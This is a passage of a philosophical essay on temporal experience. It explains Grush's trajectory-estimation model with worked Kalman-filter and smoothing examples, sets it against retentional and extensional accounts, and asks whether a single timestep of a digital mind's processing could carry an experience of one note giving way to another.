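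Viera's example of mirroring is hearing an 80 ms tone. On the model he favors, a sound sets off changing activity in a network of neurons, like ripples after a pebble falls into a pool, and the pattern at any moment depends on how long ago the sound began. This would explain why people's accuracy in judging very short tones depends on whether the gap after an earlier tone is fixed or varies, since activity from the earlier tone would still be present. The effect disappears for tones longer than 300 ms. The network passes through states that represent 50, 60 and 70 ms before it reaches the state that represents 80 ms. He counts these earlier states as parts of the experience, in an order that matches its content.

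An atomist has good replies to this example. A duration of 70 ms is not a stage of the tone that comes before a stage of 80 ms, because both start when the tone does. The ripple model also implies that the current pattern alone carries the information about elapsed time, as a retentional theorist would hope. Viera answers that experiences are not instantaneous, so we must consider the whole process. But an experience can take some time without taking the full 80 ms, and the final pattern, lasting perhaps a few milliseconds, might be enough.

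His counterexample to extensionalism concerns order across the senses. If a flash regularly follows a button press after a short delay, people get used to the delay. When experimenters then shorten or remove it, people sometimes see the flash as coming before the press. Cai and colleagues explain this with neurons tuned to particular delays between two signals. These neurons feed two opposed groups, one for each order, and the balance of activity between the groups determines which event seems to come first. Adaptation shifts the balance, so the same timing can produce a different perceived order. The activity leading to this result does not represent the press or the flash at successive times, so nothing in it mirrors the perceived order.

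Extensional theorists can say that all this happens before the experience, which then unfolds in the perceived order. Viera thinks this extra phase is unnecessary, since the mechanism has already supplied the information about order. His argument appeals to simplicity and, like Lee's, relies on a doubtful inference from processing to experience. But if he is right, neither atomism nor extensionalism is true in general. A retentional theorist can accept that, because one real case is enough to show that a brief state can carry an experience of succession.

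### Arstila's challenge

Arstila questions what extended content contributes. His criticism applies to extensional and retentional models, since both hold that we experience succession because a single experience includes the earlier and later events.

Rick Grush argues that perceiving motion requires content that spans an interval, because motion takes time. Arstila replies that some theorists explain experiences of change with snapshots alone. Unlike Reid and Chuard, these theorists accept that we experience succession. They suggest that hearing the note C might unconsciously affect how a listener hears D, so that she hears D as following even though C is no longer in her experience. Whether this explanation is correct is an empirical question, but Arstila thinks its availability shows that experiences of succession do not logically require a specious present.

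Arstila also argues that extended content is not sufficient. Two sounds 50 ms apart, coming from different places, usually seem successive, but people usually report a sound and a flash 50 ms apart as simultaneous. Both pairs fit easily into one specious present, so he concludes that something else must account for the difference. He makes a similar point about causation. When a moving object hits a stationary one that starts moving within 67 ms, people commonly report seeing the first object make the second one move. They report this only about half the time if the delay is 100 to 133 ms or the direction changes by 45 degrees.

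The obvious reply is that the stimuli have the same spacing but the contents don't, because the viewer's experience represents the sound and the flash as simultaneous. Arstila answers that the experiences shouldn't vary, because everything falls within one specious present. This is unconvincing, since a half-second window can include a sound and a flash without fixing where in the window each appears. The causal example shows at most that seeing one object push another requires more than seeing when and where each moved.

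Extended content might instead be the input to perceptual processes that produce the experience of succession. These processes take time, so the listener would hear C and D first and experience their succession a little later, which isn't how listening seems. Arstila argues that the delay would be long enough to notice. Brain areas involved in seeing motion take at least 50 ms to exchange signals, and people can judge the order of two flashes just 5 ms apart. However, being able to order two flashes doesn't show that anyone could detect a lag between seeing them and experiencing their succession.

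Lee's account avoids the delay because trace integration takes place before the experience, which then presents the lightning, the thunder and their order together. Grush's model, in which later states can revise what earlier ones represented, may avoid it too, though Arstila doubts that it fits the evidence. He would object to Lee that if unconscious traces explain how we experience order, snapshot theorists can appeal to them as well, and defenders of the specious present need a new reason to believe in it. Arstila claims only to have shown that these defenders haven't explained what the specious present does, not to have refuted it.

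Retentionalists can answer that the experience of succession consists in having temporally extended content, rather than being caused by it. To hear D follow C is to be in a state that presents C, D and their order. The snapshot theorist must explain how someone could hear D as following C when C is no longer part of what she hears. An unconscious effect of C might make D sound as if it followed something, but the listener hears it follow C in particular. If memory has to supply C, her experience begins to resemble noticing that an hour hand has moved, rather than seeing it move.

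## Trajectory estimation: a model of what the momentary state contains

If hearing D follow C consists in being in a state that presents C, D and their order, we should be able to specify what that state contains. Husserl described its structure, and Lee argued that the brain gathers the information such a state would need, but neither account is specific enough to program. The philosopher Rick Grush proposed a more specific model, trajectory estimation, in *Internal models and the construction of time* (2005), using methods that engineers developed for tracking objects with unreliable instruments. In this model, the brain at each moment estimates a stretch of events from the recent past to the near future.

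### Estimating the present

A ship's navigation system has two imperfect sources of information about the ship's position. A model of how ships move predicts the next position from the last one, and sensors give readings that contain errors. The Kalman filter is a standard method for combining the two.

The simplest case is a quantity that drifts at random, such as how far the ship lies to one side of its course. Let p(t) be its true value at step t, and z(t) the sensor's measurement at that step:

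p(t) = p(t − 1) + drift

z(t) = p(t) + error

The drift and the error are random amounts that average zero. Their variances, which measure how widely they scatter, are q for the drift and r for the error. The filter has no access to p(t). It stores its latest estimate, p̂(t − 1), together with P, the variance of the error in that estimate. When a measurement arrives, the filter goes through three operations:

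predict: p̄(t) = p̂(t − 1)

compare: e(t) = z(t) − p̄(t)

correct: p̂(t) = p̄(t) + K × e(t)

The prediction p̄(t) is the old estimate, because the drift is as likely to go one way as the other. It is less certain than the old estimate because the quantity may have drifted since then, so its error has the larger variance M = P + q. The difference e(t) between measurement and prediction is the prediction error. The gain, K = M / (M + r), is the share of the prediction error that is added to the prediction to get the new estimate. With a poor sensor, r is large and K is close to 0, so the measurement hardly changes the estimate. With a very good sensor, K is close to 1 and the new estimate is close to the measurement. P then takes the new value (1 − K) × M, and the cycle starts again. Tracking a ball in flight would require a prediction rule that includes the ball's speed, but the three operations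 would be the same.

Each cycle is an update in the sense defined earlier and produces an estimate of a single instant. Even a filter that stores the ball's speed does not store where the ball was a moment ago. *Internal models and the construction of time* describes such schemes as letting time be its own representation, meaning that the model's state changes along with the thing it models, and no single state represents a stretch of time. A mind whose perceptions were estimates like these would fit the cinematic model, or at best a version of it in which each snapshot includes a speed.

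### Estimating a stretch of time

Grush's change is to keep the recent estimates, continue revising them, and add predictions. Engineers call this kind of revision smoothing, and it uses later measurements to improve an estimate of an earlier state. *On the temporal character of temporal experience, its scale non-invariance* (Grush, 2016) gives the example of opening your eyes to see a bowling ball rolling towards the pins. You can tell roughly where it was a moment before, although you weren't looking, because bowling balls don't suddenly come into existence and they tend to travel in straight lines.

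For the drifting quantity, the smoothed estimate of the previous step is

p̃(t − 1) = p̂(t − 1) + C × (p̂(t) − p̄(t))

The expression in brackets is the amount by which the new measurement moved the estimate of the present. The smoothing gain, C = P / M, is the fraction of that amount the system passes back to the previous step. Applying the rule again passes the same fraction of that step's revision back another step. To estimate the future, the system runs its prediction rule forward without new measurements.

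At each time t, the system therefore has a list:

p̃(t − j), …, p̃(t − 1), p̂(t), p̄(t + 1), …, p̄(t + k)

The momentary state contains j smoothed estimates of the past, one filtered estimate of the present and k predictions. Grush estimates that these cover about 200 ms, with about 100 ms on either side of the present. *Predictive Processing and the Phenomenology of Time Consciousness* (Wiese, 2017) explains where these figures come from. Two flashes about 100 ms apart at different places can look like a single moving light, which suggests that a later stimulus can alter the perception of events up to 100 ms earlier. The figure for predictions comes from studies of representational momentum, in which people judge the last position of a moving object to be slightly farther along its path than it was.

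The window's length is a conjecture about human perception, and the mathematics doesn't fix j or k. With timesteps of 1 ms, the list would have 201 entries, too few to cover a whole 250 ms note but enough to include the change from C to D. Grush doesn't claim that the brain uses Kalman's equations, and as Wiese notes, the model leaves open how the brain would compute its estimates.

### One measurement and four estimates

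A small calculation, which is not Grush's own, shows what the change amounts to. Let the drift and the measurement error both have variance 1. After many steps, P settles at 0.618 and M at 1.618, so the gain is 0.618 and the smoothing gain is 0.382. Let the list cover two past steps, the present and one future step. All the estimates stand at 0, and at step 10 a measurement of 1 arrives:

now: 0 + 0.618 × (1 − 0) = 0.618

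one step ago: 0 + 0.382 × (0.618 − 0) = 0.236

two steps ago: 0 + 0.382 × (0.236 − 0) = 0.090

next step: 0.618

The table below gives the list at steps 9 and 10, and then at step 11 for two possible measurements.

| List held at | Step 7 | Step 8 | Step 9 | Step 10 | Step 11 | Step 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Step 10, after measuring 1 | | 0.090 | 0.236 | 0.618 | 0.618 | |
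| Step 11, after measuring 1 again | | | 0.271 | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.854 |
| Step 11, after measuring 0 | | | 0.180 | 0.472 | 0.236 | 0.236 |

The list at step 10 represents a movement, since it puts the quantity at 0.090, then 0.236, then 0.618. Its entries all exist together in one stored state, like the two lights from which Susan learned the order of events. A plain Kalman filter would have only 0.618. The prediction for step 11 doesn't continue the rise, because in a random walk one rise is no reason to expect another. A model that included speed would predict a further rise.

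The state at step 10 also contains a revised estimate of the past. At step 9, the system estimated the quantity at 0. At step 10, it estimates that the quantity had already reached 0.236 at step 9, because a jump from 0 to 0.618 in a single step is less likely than a climb that began earlier. If the next measurement is also 1, this interpretation becomes stronger. If it is 0, the interpretation becomes weaker because the first measurement of 1 now looks more like an error, and the estimate for step 10 falls from 0.618 to 0.472.

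Revision makes the estimates more accurate. The error variance for a step is 0.618 when the system first estimates it as the present, falls to 0.472 after one more measurement, and never goes below 0.447, however many more arrive. In this example, most of the improvement therefore comes from the first revision. The system adds 0.618 of each new prediction error to its estimate of the present, 0.236 to its estimate of the previous step, and 0.090 to its estimate of the step before that. It can therefore compute the new list of estimates from the old list and the new measurement, without storing old measurements.

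### The cutaneous rabbit

Grush's main evidence comes from illusions in which a later stimulus changes how people perceive an earlier one. *Husserl, the Brain and Cognitive Science*, a supplement to Dainton's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a case that Geldard and Sherrick reported in 1972. They attached devices to people's arms at the wrist, at the elbow and in between. Each device in turn, starting at the wrist, gave five taps lasting 2 ms each. Although the taps came in three clusters, people felt them as evenly spaced, travelling from the wrist to the elbow and often a little beyond it, as though a small animal were hopping up the arm.

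The second tap lands at the wrist, but people feel it further up the arm. This is puzzling because nothing has touched the arm anywhere else when the tap lands, so the brain has no information at that point that could explain the displacement.

On Grush's model, the brain at first represents the second tap as occurring at the wrist. As taps arrive further up the arm, it revises its estimate of the recent past and places the second tap along the path of a single, evenly moving source, because such a source is the more likely cause of the taps. When the experimenter asks what happened, people report the later estimate and don't remember the earlier one.

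A similar illusion occurs in vision. When Kolers and von Grünau showed people two spots of different colours for 150 ms each, with a gap of 50 ms between them, viewers saw one spot moving back and forth and changing colour midway. The change of colour appears to happen before the second spot comes on. Grush can say that the earliest estimates contain no movement or change of colour, and that later estimates add both.

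The model's timing suits the coloured spots better than the taps. The spots are 50 ms apart, so the first is still within the window when the second appears. But the sixth tap is the first to land away from the wrist, and it comes four intervals after the second. If the window reaches back only 100 ms, it includes both taps only when successive taps are no more than 25 ms apart. With wider spacing, the second tap drops out of the window before the sixth provides a reason to move it. The model would then need a longer window, or some way to revise memory after the window has passed.

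### Revising an experience or delaying it

Grush thinks these illusions count against extensional models. Suppose a light flashes at the left of a dark screen, and 100 ms later another flashes at the right. The viewer sees one light move across. Halfway through the interval, the screen is black, so the viewer presumably experiences a black screen. But an experience of continuous movement has the light in the middle of the screen at that time. Extensional theorists hold that the experience of movement is made up of the experiences that actually occurred during the interval, and one of these seems to have the wrong content. They can't reply that a false memory replaces the black screen, because if a present perception and a memory of the light in the middle are enough for an experience of movement, then the retentional theorist was right.

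In a 2008 passage that Grush quotes, Dainton answers that experience is delayed. The brain takes perhaps 50 to 100 ms to work out a single coherent version of events from incomplete and conflicting data, and only this version reaches consciousness. The brain registers the first flash as stationary, but not consciously, so the viewer never experiences anything that needs replacing. Likewise, the brain would register the rabbit's second tap at the wrist, but the subject would not feel it there.

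Grush accepts that this removes the contradiction but thinks it delays perception more than Dainton realises. All perception takes some minimum time, including perception of the second flash. If processing takes 50 ms, say, and the flashes are 100 ms apart, the viewer could have become aware of the first flash after 50 ms, but on Dainton's account she has to wait until 150 ms. The brain also can't predict whether a second flash is coming, so it would have to delay every perception in every sense throughout waking life, even though waiting rarely helps.

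Such a delay matters because people believe they act on what they consciously perceive, and many sports leave no time to spare. Dainton could say that unconscious processes, which don't have to wait, control fast movements. Grush replies that conscious experience would then get the improved version too late to use it, while the processes that guide the movement would not get it.

Grush's own model improves its estimates of earlier steps without delaying its first estimates. In the calculation above, a system that waited one step before estimating would give its figure for step 10 at step 11, and the figure would be 0.708 or 0.472, depending on the second measurement. The trajectory list contains the same figure at step 11, and it had already supplied a rougher figure of 0.618 at step 10. Grush adds that waiting saves no computation. To infer what happened earlier, a system needs an estimate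 of the current situation and expectations about how things usually develop, and it can use both to make predictions too.

These arguments show that the brain would do well to keep revisable estimates, but they are weaker as arguments about which estimates are conscious. Memory, speech and planning can all wait a tenth of a second, so a late but more accurate experience might still be useful, and Grush concedes that opinions about the balance of advantages and disadvantages can differ widely. His account also has the awkward implication that people feel the second tap at the wrist for an instant and then have no memory of it. Both accounts predict that people will report a tap further up the arm, so their reports can't be used to tell which account is right. Daniel Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne argued in 1992 that there is no single set of definite facts about the timing of experience at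 this scale. If so, there is no answer to whether the brain revised the experience or delayed it.

Extensional theorists have also tried to do without the delay. Hoerl suggested in 2009 that the experience before the second flash is neutral between a light that stays still and one that is starting to move, and stops being neutral only once the second flash has had its effect. Grush asks what this neutrality could be. Either the experience has no content about whether the light is moving, or its content is ambiguous, like a line drawing of a cube that people can see in more than one way. Both are strange ways to describe looking at a screen that has gone black. Phillips holds that the experience during the gap has a definite content, which depends partly on whether a second flash follows. Builes and Impagnatiello found this kind of dependence on the future absurd in Lee's atoms.

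### How the model differs from Husserl's

The smoothed, filtered and predicted estimates look like counterparts of retention, primal impression and protention, and Grush has presented the model as an information-processing analogue of Husserl's structure. However, the labels in the list describe how the system computes each estimate, not how the event appears to the subject. Husserl holds that the sounding note and the retained note appear in different ways, whereas in Grush's model one perceptual state presents the whole interval in the same way. Grush therefore thinks the model belongs with Lee's atomic view rather than with standard retentional accounts. In 2016 he added that the state presents events within the 200 ms only as earlier or later than one another and marks none of them as now.

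Grush also rejects Husserl's picture of notes that sink passively into the past. He thinks the brain constructs a new estimate of the whole interval each time, starting from the previous estimate. This breaks Husserl's rule that no retention can occur without an earlier impression. In the table, the list at step 10 gives the quantity at step 9 as 0.236, a figure that no earlier list gave for that step. Similarly, the viewer of the two flashes comes to see a light in the middle of the screen, although no earlier perception included a light there. Husserl meant his rule for veridical hearing of a melody, but if the brain works as Grush thinks, the rule does not hold for perception in general.

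Grush's list also lacks a counterpart to Husserl's longitudinal retention, which is directed at earlier phases of hearing. The list has entries for what happened at steps 8 and 9 but none for what the system estimated at those steps. One could add such entries, but the illusions give a reason not to. If people retained their earlier estimates, they ought to notice that the second tap had moved.

### Earlier attempts to find retention in the brain

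Other researchers had already looked for retention in neural processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Francisco Varela proposed that groups of neurons firing in synchrony for about a second underlie the experienced present. The state of such a group depends on its earlier states, so the past affects the present without the group having to represent the past. Tim van Gelder similarly proposed that when an artificial neural network recognises a sound, its current position among its possible states "stores" how the sound unfolded.

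Dan Lloyd thought retention required more than this, since the later state has to contain the earlier one in all its detail. He used a recurrent network, which copies the activity of its inner units at each cycle and feeds the copy back to them at the next. The network received beeps at random times, each followed by a "boop" after a fixed interval, and it learned to predict when the boop would come. Lloyd then trained a second network on the activity of the first network's inner units. After several million cycles, the second network could extract the current input, the next output and, less accurately, the previous state of those units. He also found that scans of human brains were more alike the closer together in time they were taken. He did not claim his networks were conscious.

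Grush objected that Varela, van Gelder and Lloyd all drew conclusions about the contents of experience from properties of its vehicles. A brain state may bear traces of earlier states without the person experiencing anything as past. He pointed out that, on Varela's and van Gelder's account, "every physical system in the universe would exhibit Husserlian retention". The temperature of a cup of tea, for example, depends on how hot it was a minute ago, but the tea doesn't retain its earlier warmth in Husserl's sense. Grush also suspected that Lloyd's brain-scan results came from how Lloyd had processed the data.

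The Kalman filter illustrates the objection, because its estimate of 0.618 depends on earlier estimates but is an estimate of the present only. The trajectory list, by contrast, has a separate entry for step 9, which later updates use as an estimate of step 9. Lloyd's second network shows that an outside observer could extract information about the past from the first network, but not that the first network itself used it as information about the past.

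### Wiese's hierarchy

Many experiences of time seem to need more than 200 ms. Wiese gives the examples of an opera singer holding a note, which we hear as continuing, and a smooth flute phrase in which each note seems to grow out of the last. Grush accounts for longer stretches by distinguishing perception from conceptual awareness. A listener doesn't mistake a note from three seconds ago for one that is still sounding, although her grasp of the phrase affects how she hears the current note. Wiese objects that if the division is sharp, then when the singer has held her note for a second, its latest part would belong to a perceptual representation and its beginning to a conceptual one, but we hear a single note. The model doesn't explain how the two representations join.

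Wiese takes his solution from computer models of birdsong by Stefan Kiebel and colleagues. In these models, a slowly changing system controls a quickly changing one, which produces the sound. A simulated listener has a model with the same two levels. It estimates the state of the slow system, uses that estimate to predict the sound, and corrects the estimate when the prediction is wrong. The filter also predicts, compares and corrects, but the listener corrects its estimate of a state one level above the sound.

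Wiese therefore gives the trajectory list two or more rows. Entries in the lower row cover short intervals, and entries in the upper row cover longer ones that extend slightly beyond the window. When the flute plays two notes smoothly, the lower row has an entry for each pitch, and the upper row has a single entry for the tone colour, which stays the same. Wiese suggests that we hear the notes as continuous because they share this part. Wiese also suggests that at very short timescales perception need not give events a definite beginning or end. Adding intermediate rows would also remove any sharp line between perceptual and conceptual representations.

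The extra row lets a momentary state represent something as having begun before the window opened, with far fewer entries than a longer list would need. But Wiese's explanation of continuity is open to Grush's criticism of Lloyd. The part that two representations share belongs to the vehicle, and it doesn't follow that the notes seem joined. Wiese calls his account a theoretical sketch, and he notes that extensional theorists could equally describe what we experience as a hierarchy of longer and shorter wholes.

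### Husserl and active inference

*Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference* (Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues, 2022) connects Husserl with a broader family of models. In active inference, an agent has a probabilistic model of the hidden causes of its sensory data. It updates its beliefs about those causes as data arrive, and it acts to bring about the data it expects or prefers.

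Husserl used the term hyletic data for the raw sensory element that limits what we can experience without itself being experienced. In the model, hyletic data correspond to the agent's observations, and perceptual experience corresponds to the hidden states that the agent infers from them. Background knowledge corresponds to the model's parameters, which include one table of how likely each observation is given each hidden state, and another of how likely each state is to follow each other state. If you walk round an oak tree, for instance, you expect more bark and branches on the far side but have no definite expectation of their arrangement. Finding spray paint there would frustrate your expectation, which Husserl called a protention. In the model, the observation conflicts with the prediction, and a quantity called free energy measures by how much. The agent then adjusts its parameters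 so that paint on the far side will be less surprising next time.

Retention is harder to place, and Albarracin and colleagues allow more than one option. In one, retention and protention correspond to how the transition table works, with beliefs about the previous state shaping estimates of the current state and of what comes next. A plain Kalman filter already does this when it predicts from its last estimate. By Grush's standard, the past would influence the current estimate without being represented in it. Albarracin and colleagues needn't accept that standard, because they read Husserl as saying that retentions are implicit components of experience, not explicit representations. Their reading is reasonable, but it offers less to someone who wants a single state to present C, D and their order. That state must include an estimate of the earlier time. Active inference models can supply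 one because they also contain beliefs about past and future states, which they use to estimate the current state.

### Whether the estimate is conscious

None of these models shows that the estimates are conscious. A supplement to Dainton's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies Grush's criticism of Varela, van Gelder and Lloyd to Grush's own model. Even if the brain contains detailed representations of short stretches of time, each existing in a brief phase of brain activity, and constantly updates them, it doesn't follow that a brief phase of experience has the same content. The same was true of Lee's integrated traces. An extensional theorist can accept that these representations exist and guide behaviour. Dainton is one of Grush's main opponents, but the point doesn't depend on accepting Dainton's view.

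Ship navigation systems, which helped inspire Grush's model, smooth over bad readings and fill gaps in their data. An engineer could easily make one keep a trajectory list, but few people would conclude that the ship then experienced its own movement. Grush's claim that the whole estimate forms part of conscious experience therefore goes beyond the engineering. The illusions give this claim some support, because people's reports match the revised estimates, but Dainton's account fits the same reports. Albarracin and colleagues are more cautious. They place their mapping within computational phenomenology, which they say takes no position on whether its models describe real processes in an agent or are only useful ways of modelling experience.

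A general theory of consciousness could in principle settle which representations are conscious, but the leading neuroscientific theories explain little about succession. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kent and Wittmann found that most of eight such theories deal only with processes shorter than 300 ms, which they associate with momentary experiences of things as simultaneous. Grush's window falls entirely within that range, although he thinks it is long enough to contain experienced succession. The two exceptions, recurrent processing theory and Georg Northoff's temporospatial theory, tie experienced succession to rhythms of brain activity that last considerably longer. If either is correct, a brain that completed a trajectory estimate in a few milliseconds would not yet have experienced succession.

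## Whether a single timestep could carry experienced succession

An engineer can list everything in a program's state at a given timestep, which nobody can do for a person's brain. So we can ask more exactly what one timestep of a program contains, and whether it could be enough for an experience of C giving way to D.

### The argument from the current state

Suppose a digital mind hears the note C for 250 steps and then D. The following argument extends the retentional model from people to programs. Its conclusion is that a single step could carry the mind's experience of the change.

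1. A program's next state depends only on its current state and its new input.
2. So anything about the last 500 ms that can still affect the program must be in its current state, unless new input brings it back.
3. A digital mind that has just heard C give way to D can act on what it heard, for example by reporting it.
4. So its current state must contain information about C, about D and about their order.
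5. If a state presents C, D and their order in the right way, its subject experiences C giving way to D, even if the state lasts for only one timestep.
6. So a single timestep could carry an experience of C giving way to D.

Steps 1 and 2 follow from the definition of a program's state. The exception in step 2 matters for a program that interacts with its surroundings. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) notes that a program's later inputs may depend on its earlier outputs. A mind that hummed C could hear the echo a few hundred steps later, but it would be hearing a new sound. Lee had to argue from neuroscience that brains combine traces of past events, whereas a program's past can affect it only through such traces.

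Step 3 does not cover experiences that their subject could never act on or report, so the argument would not apply if hearing C give way to D could leave no trace at all.

Step 5 is the retentional premise, and the other two models reject it. A cinematic theorist would say that the state contains a perception of D and a memory of C. An extensional theorist would say that the experience is the process that runs across hundreds of steps, and that the current state contains only what the mind needs to talk about it afterwards. On the extensional view, a single state could record the order of events without being an experience of their succession.

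Retentional and extensional accounts of a timestep still differ even though every update takes some time. Dainton defines the extensional model as the view that experiences are extended in time and "thus" able to include change. Lee complains that everyone can accept this definition, because any experience that consists in a physical process is extended. Phillips answers that Lee overlooks the word "thus". Dainton thinks experiences can include change because they are extended, whereas Lee thinks their duration explains nothing about what they present. Making the update longer or shorter therefore doesn't turn a retentional account of a timestep into an extensional one.

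Another reason to reject step 5 is the view that experience flows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "strong dynamism" for the claim that some or all experience has an inherent, directed flow, and attributes it to Bergson, O'Shaughnessy and Dainton. O'Shaughnessy went further, holding that experience is necessarily in flux. If he was right, a state that ended after one step could present a change but would lack the flux that every experience has. Moderate dynamists accept that we perceive change directly but deny that experience has this further flow, so they have no such reason to reject a one-step experience. A retentional theorist could also say that the flow is part of what the state presents, though that is a lot for the content of a single state to include.

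### Three ways to hold the past

Step 4 requires only that the information be somewhere in the state. How a program holds it affects whether step 5 could apply.

The simplest method is a buffer that keeps copies of the last 500 inputs in order. At each step, every copy moves along one place, the new input takes the first place and the oldest copy drops out. A copy's place shows how long ago the input arrived. The buffer is exact, and in an ordinary run it contains only what the program received, which fits Husserl's rule that retention needs an earlier impression. But copies of inputs are not yet representations of notes. Middle C vibrates about 262 times a second, or once every 3.8 ms, so a 1 ms sample of sound contains about a quarter of a vibration, and no single entry in the buffer has a pitch. The program would have to compare many entries to detect a C.

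A decaying trace takes far less memory. The program keeps one number, multiplies it by a fixed fraction at each step and adds the new input:

trace now = 0.9 × previous trace + new input

Suppose a program's only record of a sound is a trace that keeps 90% of its value at each step. A pulse of 1 leaves 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two and 0.349 after ten. A pulse of 0.349 arriving now leaves the same value, so the program cannot distinguish a loud sound ten steps ago from a soft sound now. Husserl warned against this confusion when he said that a retained tone is not a faint one.

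A second trace that decays faster, at 0.8 a step, separates these two cases. But two traces don't separate every history from every other, as the last row of this table shows.

| What the program received | Trace at 0.9 | Trace at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A pulse of 1 ten steps ago | 0.349 | 0.107 |
| A pulse of 0.349 now | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| A pulse of 1.089 fifteen steps ago and one of 0.211 five steps ago | 0.349 | 0.107 |

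If there can have been only one pulse, the two traces are enough to work out its size and age. If there may have been two, the program needs more traces with other rates of decay.

*Differential Functionalism* (Balduzzi, 2026) gives such a spread of rates a role in experience itself. Balduzzi starts with a clock that chimes five times. The chimes are identical, but the earlier ones affect how we hear the later ones. He hypothesises that the structure of experience depends on how small changes in a system's inputs would change its outputs. In a network without memory, each output depends only on the input at the same step, so a run of the network is a series of separate instants. Traces connect the steps but also blur them. Balduzzi scores a stretch of steps by multiplying two quantities, roughly the number of independent differences that reach the outputs and how hard it is to split the stretch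 into unconnected parts.

A single moment scores 1 on this measure. With one rate of decay, stretches of several steps score less than 1, so the system has only an instantaneous present. Over a window of 12 steps, the best score is 0.85 with one rate and about 1.4 with six traces that decay at widely spread rates. With the six traces, the present by this measure is about three times as long as the slowest trace's timescale, the number of steps that trace takes to fall to about 37 percent of its initial strength. A slowest timescale of 50 steps gives a present of 155 steps. By the same ratio, a present of 500 steps would need a slowest timescale of about 160 steps.

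However, these results do not support the claim about a single timestep. Balduzzi's present of 155 steps consists of outputs at 155 successive steps, so it is a stretch of processing that resembles an extensional specious present more than a retentional one. He also bases the measure on physical interactions, and conjectures that brains sustain the past as duration, whereas computer hardware stores it, which breaks up the interactions. His examples show how a spread of traces preserves more of the past. It is still a hypothesis that the score tracks experience, although he lists brain-stimulation results that would count against it.

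The third method is Grush's trajectory estimate. Like a buffer, it has a separate entry for each step, but the entries are revisable estimates of what happened, and the program can produce them without copies of old inputs. When an entry represents C as sounding 100 steps ago, the program itself uses that entry as an estimate of what happened then. A trace of 0.349 has no entry for any earlier time. The trace might help the program produce one, but until the program does something like that, the trace reflects the past only as a cup of tea's temperature does.

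### Why a log file does not hear a melody

Suppose a program writes two lines to a file on disk, one recording the note C at 0 ms and the other recording the note D at 250 ms. If the program can read the file later, the file is part of its state. The file contains both notes and their order, but few people would conclude that the program heard C give way to D.

The file represents order explicitly, at least for a program that treats the numbers as times. A set of decaying traces may do worse, because someone who knew the decay rates could work out the order even if the program never did. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) includes an indicator called "time-ordering", which is the ability to represent the order of events and distinguish earlier from later. A program that sorts a log by date arguably has this ability, so the indicator can't be enough for experienced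 succession.

Integrated information theory leads to a stricter requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Singhal, Mudumba and Srinivasan found the theory's snapshots hard to reconcile with the continuity of experience, and proposed adding an axiom that experience is always extended in time and directed. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) describes the experienced present as containing many shorter moments. Each moment points away from the now towards what has just passed, and it includes shorter moments and lies within longer ones. Neighbouring moments overlap and fuse into a longer one. On this account, a moment in isolation could not feel extended.

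The lines in the log have none of these relations to each other. The number 250 is larger than 0, but nothing connects the two lines until a program compares them. A trajectory list comes closer, since revising one entry revises its neighbours. It would still not satisfy some of the theory's proponents if it ran on an ordinary computer. According to Campero and colleagues, they argue that consciousness depends on the physical connections in the hardware and not on what the hardware simulates.

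The notes must also be available together. If the program reads one line of the log per update, no update has both C and D. The program could keep the first line in working memory while it reads the second, but then the copy in working memory does what retention is supposed to do, and the file on the disk is no longer needed.

If the program loads the whole file in one update, it has both notes and their order at once. But it seems to know that D followed C the way a person knows that an hour hand has moved, without perceiving the change. Phillips suggests how retention might provide that perception. A listener may hear the note re differently when it comes after do, as following on from do. Her awareness of do then survives in how she hears re, and she doesn't have to retrieve do separately.

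This suggests a rough test for programs. If information about C helps produce the representation of D in the same update, it belongs to the perception of D. If the program identifies D first and then consults a record of C, it has something more like memory. Trajectory estimation passes, because the entries for earlier steps help determine the estimate of the current one. A log file normally fails. But a ship's navigation system also passes, so the test can at most identify which states would present succession perceptually if their subjects were conscious.

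### The stored state or the update

So far, "timestep" has meant both the state a program stores and the update that turns it into the next state. An experience might belong to the state, to the update, or to both together.

A forum post, *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness*, describes three cases in which the recorded states of a simulated brain are either replayed or only stored. In the first, a computer simulates a brain and its surroundings as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. The computer saves the whole grid at every step and later plays the recording back, loading each saved frame into its working memory for exactly as long as it was there originally. In the second, nobody plays the recording, and the frames stay on the disk. In the third, somebody stores each frame on a separate disk and moves the disks further apart, perhaps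 into different galaxies. The post's author tentatively accepts that the mind would be conscious during the playback, but finds this very hard to accept for the disk and is unsure why.

The retentional model makes these cases harder. If each frame contains the last 500 ms in the right form, and the stored state alone carries the experience, then a single frame on a disk would carry an experience of C giving way to D, however far away the other frames are. The frame would carry it for as long as the disk survived. This is a strong reason to think that a stored state isn't enough for experience.

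If the experience belongs to the update, neither the disk nor the playback has it. In the playback, frame 300 comes from the recording, not from frame 299, so the program's rule never runs. This agrees with the author's suggestion that the rule may be what matters. But the working memory goes through the same states in both cases, and it is fair to ask why the source of a frame should make such a difference. As Campero and colleagues describe the general problem, whether a machine is computing something depends partly on what it would have done with other inputs, whereas consciousness seems to depend only on what actually happens. The post also raises the difficulty that one could record the computer's transistors while they apply the rule, and play that back on a larger computer.

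A retentional theorist would most naturally say that the experience belongs to the state as the program uses it in an update. The state supplies the content, and the update makes the experience an event. This doesn't solve the playback puzzle, but it avoids implying that an experience lasts as long as the disk that stores the state.

It also suits Lee's version of the model, on which a timestep's experience would last as long as the update, which is 10 ms on the slow machine described earlier and 0.1 ms on the fast one. In both cases, the experience's content would span 500 ms of simulated time. Strictly instantaneous experiences fit much less well, because halfway through an update the memory may contain a mixture of old and new values, such as a buffer in which only half the entries have moved. Someone who thinks a person is conscious at an instant would have to say what the subject experiences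 at that instant. They could instead choose an instant between updates, when the stored state is complete, but it is again unclear why a state stored on a disk would not be conscious.

### One step, a written past and a long pause

Suppose an engineer saves a program's state after 299 steps, when D has been sounding for 49 ms. She loads it into a machine, lets the machine compute one more step and switches it off. Lee's view implies that this step could carry a whole experience of C giving way to D. On the extensional model, the step is at most a small part of such an experience. If the shortest complete experiences last half a second, then whether the step belonged to an experience may depend on whether the engineer let the machine keep running. Builes and Impagnatiello found this kind of dependence on the future absurd. Behaviour could not show whether the step carried an experience, because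 even a one-word report would take many more steps.

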